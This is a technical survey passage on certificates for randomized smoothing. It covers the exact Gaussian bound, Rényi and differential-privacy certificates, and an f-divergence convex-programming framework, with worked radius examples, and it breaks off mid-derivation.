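# f-Divergence and Functional-Optimization Certificates for Randomized Smoothing

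## Smoothed classifiers and the exact worst-case bound

Randomized smoothing builds a classifier whose answer provably stays the same when its input changes by a bounded amount. It is a defence against adversarial examples. Given an image that a neural network labels correctly, an attacker can usually find a change too small for the human eye to see that makes the network return a wrong label. Many defences worked in experiments until a stronger attack broke them. A certified defence, such as randomized smoothing, comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks not yet invented.

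Most certified defences depend on analysing the network's weights and layers, and in 2019 none of these had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label, and the proof uses only these votes and the noise distribution. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible proof of this kind for Gaussian noise. Later work extends the idea to other noise distributions and other attacks, but the proofs often cover only smaller changes to the input.

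### The vote and the attack

Randomized smoothing turns a given model, the base classifier f, into a smoothed classifier g. At an input x, g returns the label c that f is most likely to assign to x + ε, where ε is random noise from a distribution the defender picks, such as independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel.

The clean distribution P is the distribution of x + ε. If an adversary adds δ to the input, the noisy input follows the shifted distribution Q, which is P moved by δ. The top probability p_A is the probability under P of the most frequent label, A, and the runner-up probability p_B is that of the second most frequent label, B.

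The threat model is the set of changes δ that the adversary can make, usually every δ whose Lp norm is at most r. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. The certified radius is the largest r for which the proof holds. The input can also be a training set. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, trained an ensemble on randomly flipped training labels and certified its vote against an attacker who flips labels.

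A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays constant around x, but that prediction can be wrong. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the prediction is correct and certified at a given radius.

"Black-box" here means that the certifier uses only the noise distribution and bounds on p_A and p_B. It does not use the network's weights or architecture, or assume that f is smooth or even deterministic. This lets the method work for a network of any size, but it also causes the method's main weakness, which is that two base classifiers with the same vote get the same certificate however different they are elsewhere.

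### The worst base classifier

A fixed change δ determines both P and Q. Certification requires proving that A still wins the vote under Q. Many base classifiers would produce the observed vote under P, and f could be any of them, so the proof has to cover the one that does worst under Q.

Let P and Q have densities p(z) and q(z). Every point z with label A adds p(z) to A's vote on the clean input and q(z) to A's vote on the changed one. The worst base classifier gives A a total vote of p_A under P and the smallest possible vote under Q. It does this by assigning label A to points in increasing order of the likelihood ratio q(z)/p(z) until the vote under P reaches p_A. This ratio is the amount a point adds to the vote under Q for each unit it adds under P.

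1. Sort all points by q(z)/p(z), from low to high.
2. Give label A to points in that order until their total probability under P reaches p_A. The result is a set S = {z : q(z)/p(z) ≤ t}, where the threshold t makes P(S) = p_A. If many points tie at t, label A goes to a random fraction of them.
3. Read off Q(S), the vote for A under the shifted distribution.

To see that nothing does worse, take any other base classifier and let h(z) be its probability of returning A at z, with a total vote of at least p_A under P. Then

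E_Q[h] − Q(S) = ∫_(outside S) h q − ∫_S (1 − h) q
≥ t · ( ∫_(outside S) h p − ∫_S (1 − h) p )
= t · ( E_P[h] − P(S) ) ≥ 0.

The first inequality holds because q exceeds t·p everywhere outside S and is at most t·p inside it.

To bound the runner-up's probability from above, we build a set T by adding points from the highest ratio downward until P(T) = p_B. Any label with probability at most p_B under P has probability at most Q(T) under Q. The perturbation δ therefore cannot change the prediction if Q(S) > Q(T).

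This is a restatement of the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. The lemma concerns a statistician who sees one draw from either P or Q and must decide which it came from. Among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the one that thresholds the likelihood ratio detects Q most often.

The bound is exact because a classifier can attain it. As long as p_A + p_B ≤ 1, the sets S and T do not overlap, so a classifier can return A on S, B on T and other labels elsewhere. This classifier produces exactly the observed vote under P. If Q(S) < Q(T), its smoothed prediction changes, and knowing only p_A, p_B and the noise, we cannot rule out that f is this classifier.

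### Gaussian noise and L2 changes

For Gaussian noise the likelihood ratio has a simple form:

q(z)/p(z) = exp( δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

It grows with the projection of z − x onto the direction of δ and depends on nothing else about z. Sorting by likelihood ratio therefore means sorting along a line, and S is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the change. Under P the projection is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the boundary sits at σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Under Q the mean of the projection moves to ‖δ‖. That gives

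Q(S) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ) and Q(T) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ ).

Setting Q(S) > Q(T) and solving for ‖δ‖ yields the radius of Cohen and colleagues:

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Only the length of δ enters, so every direction is equally dangerous and the certified region is exactly an L2 ball.

Suppose there are two classes, with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 1. Then p_B = 0.1 and the radius is Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.282. After a change of length 1, the worst-case vote for A is 0.611, and at length 1.282 it falls to one half. This radius is a benchmark for other certificates, since no valid certificate based on the same vote and the same noise can exceed it. With more than two classes, the radius also depends on the runner-up's vote. If p_A is 0.9 but the runner-up has only 0.05, the radius rises to 1.463.

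For a fixed p_A, raising σ increases the certified radius, but more noise also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p_A. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 12% at radius 3 with σ = 1. Plain accuracy fell from 67% to 44% as σ rose from 0.25 to 1. For scale, a radius of 1 lets the attacker change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or a hundred pixels by 25 levels each.

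The bound is exact given only the class probabilities under noise, so it can underestimate the robustness of a particular classifier. For a two-class linear classifier the gap is zero, because the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. For other classifiers the gap can be arbitrarily large. Cohen and colleagues constructed a family of examples on the number line, including one with σ = 1 in which the base classifier returns −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and +1 everywhere else. At x = 0 the label +1 has probability 0.54, which certifies a radius of 0.1. Yet an interval of that width never contains half the probability of a unit Gaussian, wherever the Gaussian is centred, so the smoothed classifier returns +1 on the whole line and its true radius is infinite.

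### Estimating the vote from samples

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier has to estimate it by sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first runs 100 noisy copies of the input through the base classifier to guess the top label. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get that label. Reusing the first 100 copies for the count would bias the estimate upward, because they were used to choose the label.

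The Clopper–Pearson method turns k votes out of n into a lower confidence bound on p_A. This bound is the value of p at which n independent draws would produce k or more successes with probability exactly α. The true p_A is at or above it with probability at least 1 − α, and the experiments used α = 0.001. The procedure uses one minus the lower bound as the upper bound on p_B, so the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹ of the lower bound. This treats every remaining vote as a vote for a single rival, and in practice most of them did go to one runner-up. The procedure abstains if the lower bound is below one half.

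A certificate computed from samples can fail, with probability at most one in a thousand. This probability is over the defender's random samples and does not depend on the attack.

Sampling also reduces the certified radius. If 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies vote for A in the two-class example, the lower bound is 0.897 and the radius is 1.265 instead of 1.282. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the radius drops to about 1.11. Even if every copy gets the same label, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which caps the radius at 2.46σ for a thousand samples, 3.20σ for ten thousand and 3.81σ for a hundred thousand. Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time.

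None of this requires Gaussian noise. Every black-box certificate needs bounds on the vote and can get them this way, so certificates differ in how they use those bounds. Below, p_A and p_B denote the bounds obtained from sampling.

### What goes wrong with other noises

The Gaussian derivation was simple because two hard problems happened to disappear. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) separates them. The first is to find the lowest possible vote for A under one fixed change, which requires the distribution of the likelihood ratio under both P and Q. The second is to search the whole threat model for the change that makes this lowest vote smallest.

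Both steps are still easy with uniform noise. Lee and colleagues add to each coordinate a number drawn uniformly from −γ to γ, so P and Q are uniform on two overlapping cubes. The likelihood ratio takes three values: 0 on the part of the clean cube outside the shifted cube, 1 on the overlap, and infinity on the rest of the shifted cube. The worst base classifier puts label A first where the ratio is 0, since all of those votes are lost after the shift. A's vote therefore falls by the share of the clean cube outside the overlap.

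For the same noise and vote, the radius depends on the threat model. An L1-bounded adversary does the most damage by putting the whole perturbation on one coordinate, and the radius for two classes is γ(2p_A − 1), or 0.8γ at p_A = 0.9. An L-infinity-bounded adversary moves every coordinate at once, and the radius in d dimensions is 2γ(1 − (1.5 − p_A)^(1/d)). For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image (d = 3,072), that is 0.00033γ at the same p_A.

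Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially with the L1 distance from x, is harder to analyze. Its log-likelihood ratio is a sum over coordinates, with the size of each term capped in proportion to the change in that coordinate. The ratio's distribution can therefore depend on how the adversary spreads the change across coordinates, even when the L1 norm is fixed.

Training-set attacks are even harder to handle. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, consider a defence that draws k examples with replacement from a training set of n and then adds noise to them. This produces a mixture distribution with n^k components. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are 10^30 components, far too many to sum over when evaluating the density. Rose and Oprea also point out that each new combination of noise and threat model needs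 a new derivation by hand, which is perhaps the bigger problem in practice.

### Divergences and data processing

A cruder approach leaves the full shape of the likelihood ratio aside and starts from a single number for how far Q lies from P. An f-divergence is such a number. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0 (a different f from the base classifier, though both letters are standard),

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[ f(dQ/dP) ],

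where dQ/dP is the likelihood ratio q/p. If Q puts probability where P has none, the definition needs an extra term for that part. The divergence is zero when Q = P and never negative, because the average of the ratio under P is 1 and a convex function's average is at least its value at the average.

When f(u) = ½|u − 1|, the divergence is total variation, ½∫|q − p|, the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P assign to the same event. When f(u) = u log u, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, ∫ q log(q/p). For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and centres ‖δ‖ apart, total variation is 2Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)) − 1 and the KL divergence is ‖δ‖²/(2σ²).

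These numbers are useful for certification because of the data-processing inequality. If draws from P and Q go through the same procedure, random or not, the f-divergence between the two output distributions is at most the f-divergence between P and Q. A base classifier is such a procedure, since it maps a noisy image to a label, so the two label distributions cannot have a larger f-divergence than the two noise distributions. This follows from the same convexity as before. Merging all points with the same label replaces their likelihood ratios with an average, and this averaging cannot increase the mean of a convex function of the ratios.

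In the two-class example, the vote for A must fall from 0.9 to 0.5 to change the prediction, so the total variation between the label distributions must be at least 0.4. Gaussian noise with σ = 1 reaches a total variation of 0.4 only at ‖δ‖ = 1.049, so no shorter perturbation can change the prediction. This proof does not require finding a worst base classifier, but the radius it certifies is 0.233 smaller than the exact value of 1.282.

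The gap between the certified bound and the exact one depends on the divergence. An early certificate for Gaussian noise used Rényi divergences, which add up over independent coordinates. Hockey-stick divergences can recover the exact bound.

To certify new types of noise and new threat models without a new derivation each time, *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham et al., 2020) enlarges the set of shifted distributions. The larger set contains every distribution within given f-divergence limits of P, not only those the adversary can produce. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2020) instead enlarges the set of base classifiers, from the one given model to every function with values between 0 and 1 that matches the observed vote.

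## Gaussian noise certified with a single Rényi divergence

In 2018, before the exact bound was known, two groups proved guarantees for smoothing with Gaussian noise by bounding how far an attack can move the distribution of the noisy input. One group took its bound from data privacy, and the other used a Rényi divergence. In the two-class example with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 1, the certified radius is 0.39 with the privacy bound, 1.03 with the Rényi bound, and 1.28 with the exact bound.

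### A certificate from differential privacy

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing results from a database without exposing the people in it. An algorithm meets it if changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Its defence, PixelDP, adds noise so that a small change to the pixels barely changes the distribution of the output.

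"Barely" has two parameters, here κ and η (privacy papers write ε and δ, letters that already have other jobs here). For every set S of outputs,

P(S) ≤ e^κ · Q(S) + η,

and the same holds with P and Q exchanged. The base classifier runs after the noise, so the limit also covers its labels. Write q_A and q_B for the votes under Q. Then q_A is at least (p_A − η)/e^κ and q_B is at most e^κ·p_B + η, and A keeps its lead if

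p_A > e^(2κ) · p_B + (1 + e^κ) · η.

By a textbook result, Gaussian noise meets the standard against changes of length r when σ = (r/κ)·√(2 ln(1.25/η)), provided κ is at most 1. The certifier tries different values of κ and η and keeps the largest r. In the running example, the largest r is 0.39, at κ ≈ 0.94 and η ≈ 0.069.

Most of the loss comes from the textbook formula. At that distance and κ, Gaussian noise meets the standard with η = 0.0016, about one-fortieth of what the formula requires. With the true η and κ = 0, the same voting condition would certify 1.049, the total-variation radius. The restriction to κ ≤ 1 also caps the certified radius at 0.57σ, even for a unanimous vote.

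The result still mattered because it was the first certificate of any kind on ImageNet. Lecuyer and colleagues put a small noisy auto-encoder (a network trained to reproduce its own input) in front of a ready-made classifier, which avoided retraining the large network from scratch. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they reported 60% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.1, and ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points.

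### The Rényi certificate, step by step

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, kept the noise and replaced the privacy condition with a Rényi divergence. For an order α other than 1,

D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_P[ (q/p)^α ].

Raising α gives more weight to the points where the likelihood ratio q/p is large. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence. For α > 1, the Rényi divergence is an increasing function of the f-divergence E_P[(q/p)^α − 1], so it satisfies the data-processing inequality even though it is not itself an f-divergence.

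**The noise.** Suppose the attacker moves the input by a distance r. Under P, the logarithm of q/p is a normal variable with mean −r²/(2σ²) and variance r²/σ². The average of its exponential, raised to the power α, is therefore exp(α(α − 1)r²/(2σ²)), and taking the logarithm leaves

D_α(Q‖P) = αr²/(2σ²).

The dimension of the image does not appear, because each coordinate contributes only its squared change, and these add up to r².

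**The labels.** By data processing, the label distributions before and after the attack differ by at most αr²/(2σ²).

**The cheapest tie.** To change the prediction, an attacker must at least bring A level with some rival, and the runner-up B is the cheapest one. The task is to find the label distribution with q_A = q_B that lies closest to the clean one, which for α > 1 means minimising the sum of p_i^(1−α)·q_i^α over all labels. Lagrange multipliers give a tidy answer. The remaining labels keep their proportions, and A and B each behave like a label whose clean probability was

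M = ( (p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)) / 2 )^(1/(1−α)).

M is the power mean of order 1 − α of p_A and p_B. Order 1 is the ordinary average, order 0 the geometric mean and order −1 the harmonic mean. The shares add up to Z = 1 − p_A − p_B + 2M, so dividing by Z turns them into probabilities. Substituting these probabilities into the sum gives Z^(1−α), so the smallest divergence that produces a tie is −log Z. Since M is smaller than the ordinary average whenever p_A and p_B differ, Z is then below 1 and this divergence is positive.

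**The radius.** The attack fails as long as the noise moves less than a tie costs, αr²/(2σ²) < −log Z. Solving for r gives the certificate of Li and colleagues:

r < σ · √( −(2/α) · log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M) ).

Every order gives a valid radius, so the certifier can compute the radius for many orders and keep the largest. This requires no extra noise samples because every order uses the same bounds on p_A and p_B.

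### What it certifies

With two classes, Z is 2M. For p_A = 0.9 and order 1, M is the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.3. A tie then requires a divergence of at least −log 0.6 = 0.511, so the radius is 1.011. At order 1.5, M falls to 0.225, a tie requires at least −log 0.45 = 0.799, and the radius is 1.032. At order 2 the radius is again 1.011. The best order is just under 1.5 and also gives 1.032 to three decimals, which is 80% of the exact radius, 1.282.

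The certificate recovers a slightly larger share of the exact radius when the vote is more confident. At p_A = 0.99, the best order is about 1.4 and the certified radius is 1.91, against an exact 2.33, or 82%. At p_A = 0.999, the share is 83%. Near an even vote, the choice of order stops mattering. For p_A = ½ + t with small t, every order gives 2tσ, while the exact radius is about 2.51tσ, so the share is √(2/π), or 79.8%. A weaker runner-up also raises the share. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the certified radius is 1.25, against an exact 1.46.

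For the same votes, this improves on PixelDP by a factor of 2.6 in the running example. Li and colleagues compared the two formulas over a grid of vote shares. Their formula always gave a larger value, and one more than twice as large when p_A and p_B were far apart.

The experiments also used stability training, which penalises a network for predicting differently on an image and its noisy copy. On the handwritten digits of MNIST with σ = 0.7, they certified 51% accuracy against every L2 change shorter than 1.4. In the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019), one reviewer suspected that most of the measured gain over PixelDP came from this training and asked for PixelDP's bound on the same network. This objection to the accuracy curves is fair, but it does not affect the comparison of formulas.

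By then Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had posted the exact bound, and the reviewers wanted to know what the paper still contributed. One changed a score after agreeing with the area chair to judge the paper's novelty as of before that publication. Another was surprised that, in the rebuttal, stability training with the looser formula outperformed the results of Cohen and colleagues. This is possible because better training raises p_A. In the running example, raising p_A from 0.90 to about 0.94 offsets the entire difference between the formulas. The same reviewer sensibly concluded that one should combine stability training with the exact bound.

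### Why a fifth of the radius disappears

For the half-space classifier that attains the exact bound, moving a distance of 1.282 changes the label probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to one half each. At order 1.5, the divergence between those two label distributions is 0.799, but the divergence between the two Gaussians is 1.232. About a third of the Gaussian divergence comes from differences within the regions. The shift increases the density at some points labelled B much more than at others, and this unevenness has no effect on the label probabilities. The certificate assumes that an attacker can use all of the divergence between the Gaussians to change the label probabilities, so its radius is the distance at which that divergence reaches 0.799.

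To use all of the allowed divergence to change votes, the attacker would need a shifted distribution whose density is five times the clean density everywhere in B's region and five ninths of it everywhere in A's. That distribution produces a tie, and its divergence from P at order 1.5 is exactly 0.799. No shifted Gaussian has this form, because its likelihood ratio keeps growing in the direction of the shift. But a single divergence value is only one average over the likelihood ratio, so it cannot rule this distribution out. At distance 1.032, the certificate's limit, A still gets at least 60% of the vote.

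Laplace noise shows that the loss depends on the noise as well as on the method. With scale λ (the density falls by a factor e over a distance λ), the likelihood ratio never exceeds e^(r/λ) for a change of L1 norm r, however the attacker spreads the change over the coordinates. Letting α go to infinity uses only this maximum. The radius becomes

r = −λ · log(1 − p_A + p_B),

or 1.609λ in the two-class example, and this is the exact value. To see why, put the whole change on one coordinate. Beyond the shifted centre the ratio equals its maximum everywhere, and at r = 1.609λ this region has clean probability 0.1 and shifted probability 0.5. A classifier that returns B exactly there reaches a tie. All of B's points share one ratio, so averaging within that region loses nothing.

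Li and colleagues cited the Laplace result as an advantage over the exact Gaussian bound, whose analysis they thought was hard to extend because it needs noise that is the same in every direction. The Gaussian formula does need such noise, but the Neyman–Pearson argument behind it also works for other kinds, as the certificates for uniform noise in a cube had already shown.

### Trying other divergences

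Replacing the Rényi divergence with another one changes only two quantities, the divergence between the two Gaussians and the smallest divergence at which the top two classes can tie. *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) derives both for five alternatives and plots the certified radius against p_A for two classes. Four of the five are equivalent to Rényi divergences. The Hellinger and Bhattacharyya distances correspond to order ½, KL is order 1, and chi-squared, the average squared deviation of q/p from 1, corresponds to order 2. Total variation is the only one with no Rényi equivalent.

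The following radii are for two classes and σ = 1.

| Certificate | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Hellinger (order ½) | 0.20 | 0.94 | 1.43 |
| KL (order 1) or chi-squared (order 2) | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.80 |
| Best Rényi order | 0.20 | 1.03 | 1.91 |
| Total variation | 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Exact bound | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 |

Hayes ranks KL below Hellinger for every p_A up to 0.998, which disagrees with the table because his comparison uses r²/σ² for the KL divergence between Gaussians instead of the correct r²/(2σ²). With the correction, KL ties with chi-squared for two classes and ranks above Hellinger for every p_A.

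He also concludes that Rényi divergence is superior to the other common choices, but his formal ranking leaves out total variation. Total variation certifies a larger radius than any Rényi order up to p_A of about 0.91, and it almost matches the exact bound when the vote is close to even. It falls far behind for confident votes because its radius can never exceed 1.35σ. So no single divergence is best at every p_A, at least for Gaussian noise.

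### Larger norms and high dimensions

In the second half of his paper, Hayes switches to generalised Gaussian noise, whose density in each coordinate is proportional to exp(−|z/σ|^s). Setting s = 1 gives Laplace noise, s = 2 gives a Gaussian with variance σ²/2, and as s grows the noise approaches a uniform distribution between −σ and σ. The idea is to match s to the norm of the attack, with s = 3 for L3 changes, s = 4 for L4, and so on, and to certify with the KL divergence.

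The difficulty is that smaller norms come along. For s = 4, the KL divergence between the clean and shifted noise is

‖δ‖₄⁴/σ⁴ + 2.03·‖δ‖₂²/σ²,

so bounding the L4 norm is not enough. An L4-bounded change spread over all d coordinates has an L2 norm d^(1/4) times as large, about 7.4 times for the 3,072 coordinates of a small CIFAR-10 image.

Hayes tested the method with σ = 0.25 on 400 test images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, drawing 100,000 noisy copies per image. His certificates roughly matched those of Li and colleagues for L2 changes and were slightly weaker than PixelDP's for L1 changes. He also reported non-negligible radii for the L3, L4 and L5 norms, but he computed them by requiring the smaller norms to stay within the same limit. A change whose L2 norm is at most r also has an L4 norm of at most r, so the L4 result certifies nothing beyond an L2 ball.

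With σ = 1, p_A = 0.99 and d = 3,072, the shared limit on the L2 and L4 norms is 0.78. The radius falls to 0.12 when only the L4 norm is limited. Ordinary Gaussian noise with the same variance and p_A certifies an L4 radius of 0.18 under the exact bound.

His negative result follows from the same formula. As the attack norm p grows and the noise shape changes to match, the coefficient of ‖δ‖₂² grows roughly like p/2, while the divergence needed to produce a tie stays fixed. The certified radius shrinks to zero unless σ grows without limit, and with that much noise no classifier can recognise the image. A moderately large p does not approximate the L-infinity norm either. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 coordinates, p would have to be about 1.35 million for the unit Lp ball to fill 99% of the unit L-infinity ball.

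Strictly, this shows only that one bound vanishes for one family of noises. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much noise any additive distribution needs. They measure an attack by the maximal relative Rényi divergence, the largest value of D_α/α over all orders above 1. For Gaussian noise, D_α/α is r²/(2σ²) at every order, so this one number determines the divergence at all orders and recovers the radius of Li and colleagues. If the maximal relative divergence is at most m, the privacy condition also holds with κ = m + 2√(m·log(1/η)) for any η.

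They proved that keeping this divergence below m for every L2 change of length r requires noise whose largest coordinate is on average at least of order r/√m. For L-infinity changes, the noise must be √d times larger. Up to constants, Gaussian noise is within a factor of √(log d) of both limits, which is 2.8 for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for ImageNet. An exponential noise designed for the L-infinity norm is off by a factor of √d, about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. With Gaussian noise, they certified around half of the CIFAR-10 images at an L-infinity radius of 0.006, on a scale where one brightness level is 0.004. With the exponential noise, the radius was 0.00015.

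So changing the shape of the noise cannot remove the dependence on dimension for certificates that use this divergence. The lower bounds do not cover every certificate, and the average largest coordinate is only a proxy for how much the noise reduces accuracy. Still, the bounds make it unlikely that Hayes simply chose the wrong noise family.

### Where the Rényi bound still has a use

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of certified robustness as a security tool, lists differential privacy, Rényi divergence and worst-case analysis as ways to derive smoothing certificates. It calls the worst-case approach "the most performant". For Gaussian noise and L2 changes, the other approaches could hardly do better, since the worst-case approach gives the exact bound.

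The Rényi bound is more useful where the exact comparison is unavailable, because it needs only an upper limit on one divergence. For example, *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) applies it to Gaussian noise from which a filter has removed some samples.

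## Certification as a convex program over f-divergence limits

The Rényi certificate compares the largest divergence an attack can cause with the smallest divergence that produces a tie. This comparison does not require Gaussian noise, the L2 norm or Rényi divergences. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* generalises it to any noise, any set of allowed changes and any f-divergence or combination of f-divergences. It finds the worst case by convex optimisation, a kind of minimisation in which every local minimum is also global.

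Earlier certificates mostly handled Gaussian or discrete noise and simple norm bounds. The abstract reports an improvement on the state of the art "in terms of computation time or certified robustness" for several image classification tasks and one audio task. The Gaussian radius for L2 perturbations is already exact, so any gain in radius has to come from another noise distribution, another threat model or more information about the base classifier.

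### A larger set that is easier to search

Each allowed change δ to the input produces a shifted distribution Q. With Gaussian noise, these distributions are the Gaussians centred within distance r of the input. This set is not convex, because a fifty-fifty mixture of two different Gaussians is not a Gaussian, and minimising over a non-convex set is hard in general.

The framework searches a larger set that does contain its mixtures:

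{ Q : D_(f_i)(Q‖P) ≤ τ_i for i = 1, …, M }.

Here f_1 to f_M are the chosen convex functions, and each limit τ_i is at least as large as the divergence that any allowed change can cause.

Every distribution the adversary can produce lies in this set, so a prediction that holds across the whole set also holds under attack. But the set also contains many distributions the adversary cannot produce, and if one of these changes the prediction, the certificate fails even when the attack is harmless. Rose and Oprea identify this as one reason the certified radius is smaller than it could be. The other is a limit τ_i above the true maximum, which a certifier may have to accept when the maximum is too hard to compute.

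### Why three numbers are enough

Suppose the certifier knows only p_A and p_B. Let θ = (p_A, p_B, 1 − p_A − p_B) be the clean vote shares of A, of B and of all other labels together, and let ζ = (ζ_A, ζ_B, ζ_C) be the same shares after the attack. The program is

minimise ζ_A − ζ_B
subject to ζ_A + ζ_B + ζ_C = 1, with no share negative,
and D_(f_i)(ζ‖θ) ≤ τ_i for i = 1, …, M.

With only three outcomes, D_f(ζ‖θ) is the sum of θ_j·f(ζ_j/θ_j) over A, B and C. If the minimum is positive, A keeps its lead.

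The original problem is to find the worst probability density on a space with thousands of dimensions. It reduces to an optimization over three numbers because every Q in the large set gives an allowed ζ, and every allowed ζ comes from such a Q.

- Given a Q, take its vote shares as ζ. By data processing, ζ is no further from θ than Q is from P, so it meets all the limits.
- Given a ζ, build Q by multiplying the clean density by ζ_A/θ_A wherever the base classifier returns A, by ζ_B/θ_B wherever it returns B, and by ζ_C/θ_C everywhere else. The likelihood ratio is then constant on each of the three regions, so D_f(Q‖P) equals D_f(ζ‖θ) exactly.

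The two problems therefore have the same minimum, whatever the three regions look like.

In practice p_A is a lower bound and p_B an upper bound, and the program remains valid. If A's true share is above p_A, reassigning some of A's points to other labels can only reduce A's lead under every Q, as can assigning extra points to a rival whose share is below p_B. The worst case therefore occurs when both bounds hold with equality, and this single case covers all the rivals.

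### An example with three classes

Take θ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and L2 changes. The exact radius is 0.683.

With a limit on total variation, the tie closest to θ moves a quarter of the vote from A to B and leaves the shares at (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). Its total variation from θ is 0.25, and the total variation between the two Gaussians is also 0.25 when their means are 0.637 apart.

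With a limit on the KL divergence, the tie with the smallest divergence from θ is (0.441, 0.441, 0.118). That divergence is 0.164, the same as in the certificate of Li and colleagues at order 1, and the radius is 0.574. The best Rényi order, about 1.4, raises the radius only to 0.577.

Total variation thus recovers 93% of the exact radius and KL 84%. As with two classes, no shifted Gaussian has the density that produces a tie at the smallest KL divergence. At distance 0.574, even the worst base classifier gives A 48.0% of the vote and B at most 39.4%.

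### What several limits gain together

With two classes, combining limits never beats the best single limit. The only possible tie is (½, ½), and the combined set excludes it only if one of the limits already does. (A distribution with B ahead cannot slip in without a tie, because the set is convex and the straight line from θ to that distribution passes through one.)

With a third class, all shares of the form (t, t, 1 − 2t) are ties. Different limits can exclude different values of t, so a combination of limits can certify a prediction even when no single limit can.

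Adding a KL limit to the total variation limit does not always increase the certified radius. At total variation's radius of 0.637, the tie (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) has a KL divergence of 0.166 from θ, which is within the KL limit of 0.203, so the added limit does not exclude it. Limits of other Rényi orders do not exclude it either, since D_α/α for this tie never exceeds 0.170.

Hockey-stick divergences combine better. The hockey-stick divergence of order β,

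H_β(Q‖P) = ∫ max(q − βp, 0),

counts only the probability that Q has in excess of β times P, and order 1 is total variation. (For β below 1, H_β becomes an f-divergence after subtracting the constant 1 − β, which changes nothing here.) In the three-class example, order 1.133 alone certifies a radius of 0.667 and order 1.407 alone certifies 0.664. The best single order, 1.255, certifies 0.674. Orders 1.133 and 1.407 together certify 0.683, the exact radius.

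At distance 0.68, the limit of order 1.133 permits a tie between A and B only if each has between 43.8% and 44.9% of the vote. The limit of order 1.407 permits a tie only if each has between 42.3% and 43.6%. These ranges don't overlap, so no tie satisfies both limits.

The gain is small in this example because B holds most of the votes that A does not. It can be much larger when the remaining votes are spread across many classes. For example, if A has half the votes and no other class has more than 1%, then θ = (0.5, 0.01, 0.49).

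| Limits imposed (σ = 1) | θ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | θ = (0.5, 0.01, 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.637 | 0.624 |
| KL | 0.574 | 0.959 |
| Total variation and KL | 0.637 | 0.963 |
| Best single hockey-stick order | 0.674 | 0.659 |
| Best two hockey-stick orders | 0.683 | 1.163 |
| Exact bound | 0.683 | 1.163 |

In the second case, KL gives a larger radius than total variation, and combining the two increases the radius slightly. Using two hockey-stick orders, here about 0.51 and 7.6, increases it much more. The low order limits how many votes A can lose, and the high order limits how many a small rival can gain. When the two orders are this far apart, no single order limits both well. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that two suitable orders always recover the exact bound.

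This advantage requires a separate upper bound on p_B. The sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues assigns all the remaining votes to one rival class, so it would abstain on the second example.

### Scores instead of votes

A network usually computes a score for each label before picking one. Let ψ(z) be the score of A minus the score of B on the noisy copy z, with scores between 0 and 1. If the smoothed classifier averages scores instead of counting votes, A scores higher than B as long as E_Q[ψ] is positive. The certifier can use the whole distribution of ψ under P, which contains more information than two vote shares.

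With the likelihood ratio w(z) = q(z)/p(z), the expectation E_Q[ψ] equals E_P[wψ]. To find the worst case, the certifier minimises this expectation over all functions w ≥ 0 with E_P[w] = 1 and E_P[f_i(w)] ≤ τ_i. This problem has one unknown for every point z, which is far too many to search directly.

Lagrange multipliers reduce the search to a few numbers. Attach a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 to each divergence limit and a multiplier κ to the condition that Q has total probability 1 (this κ has nothing to do with the privacy parameter). For every w that meets the conditions,

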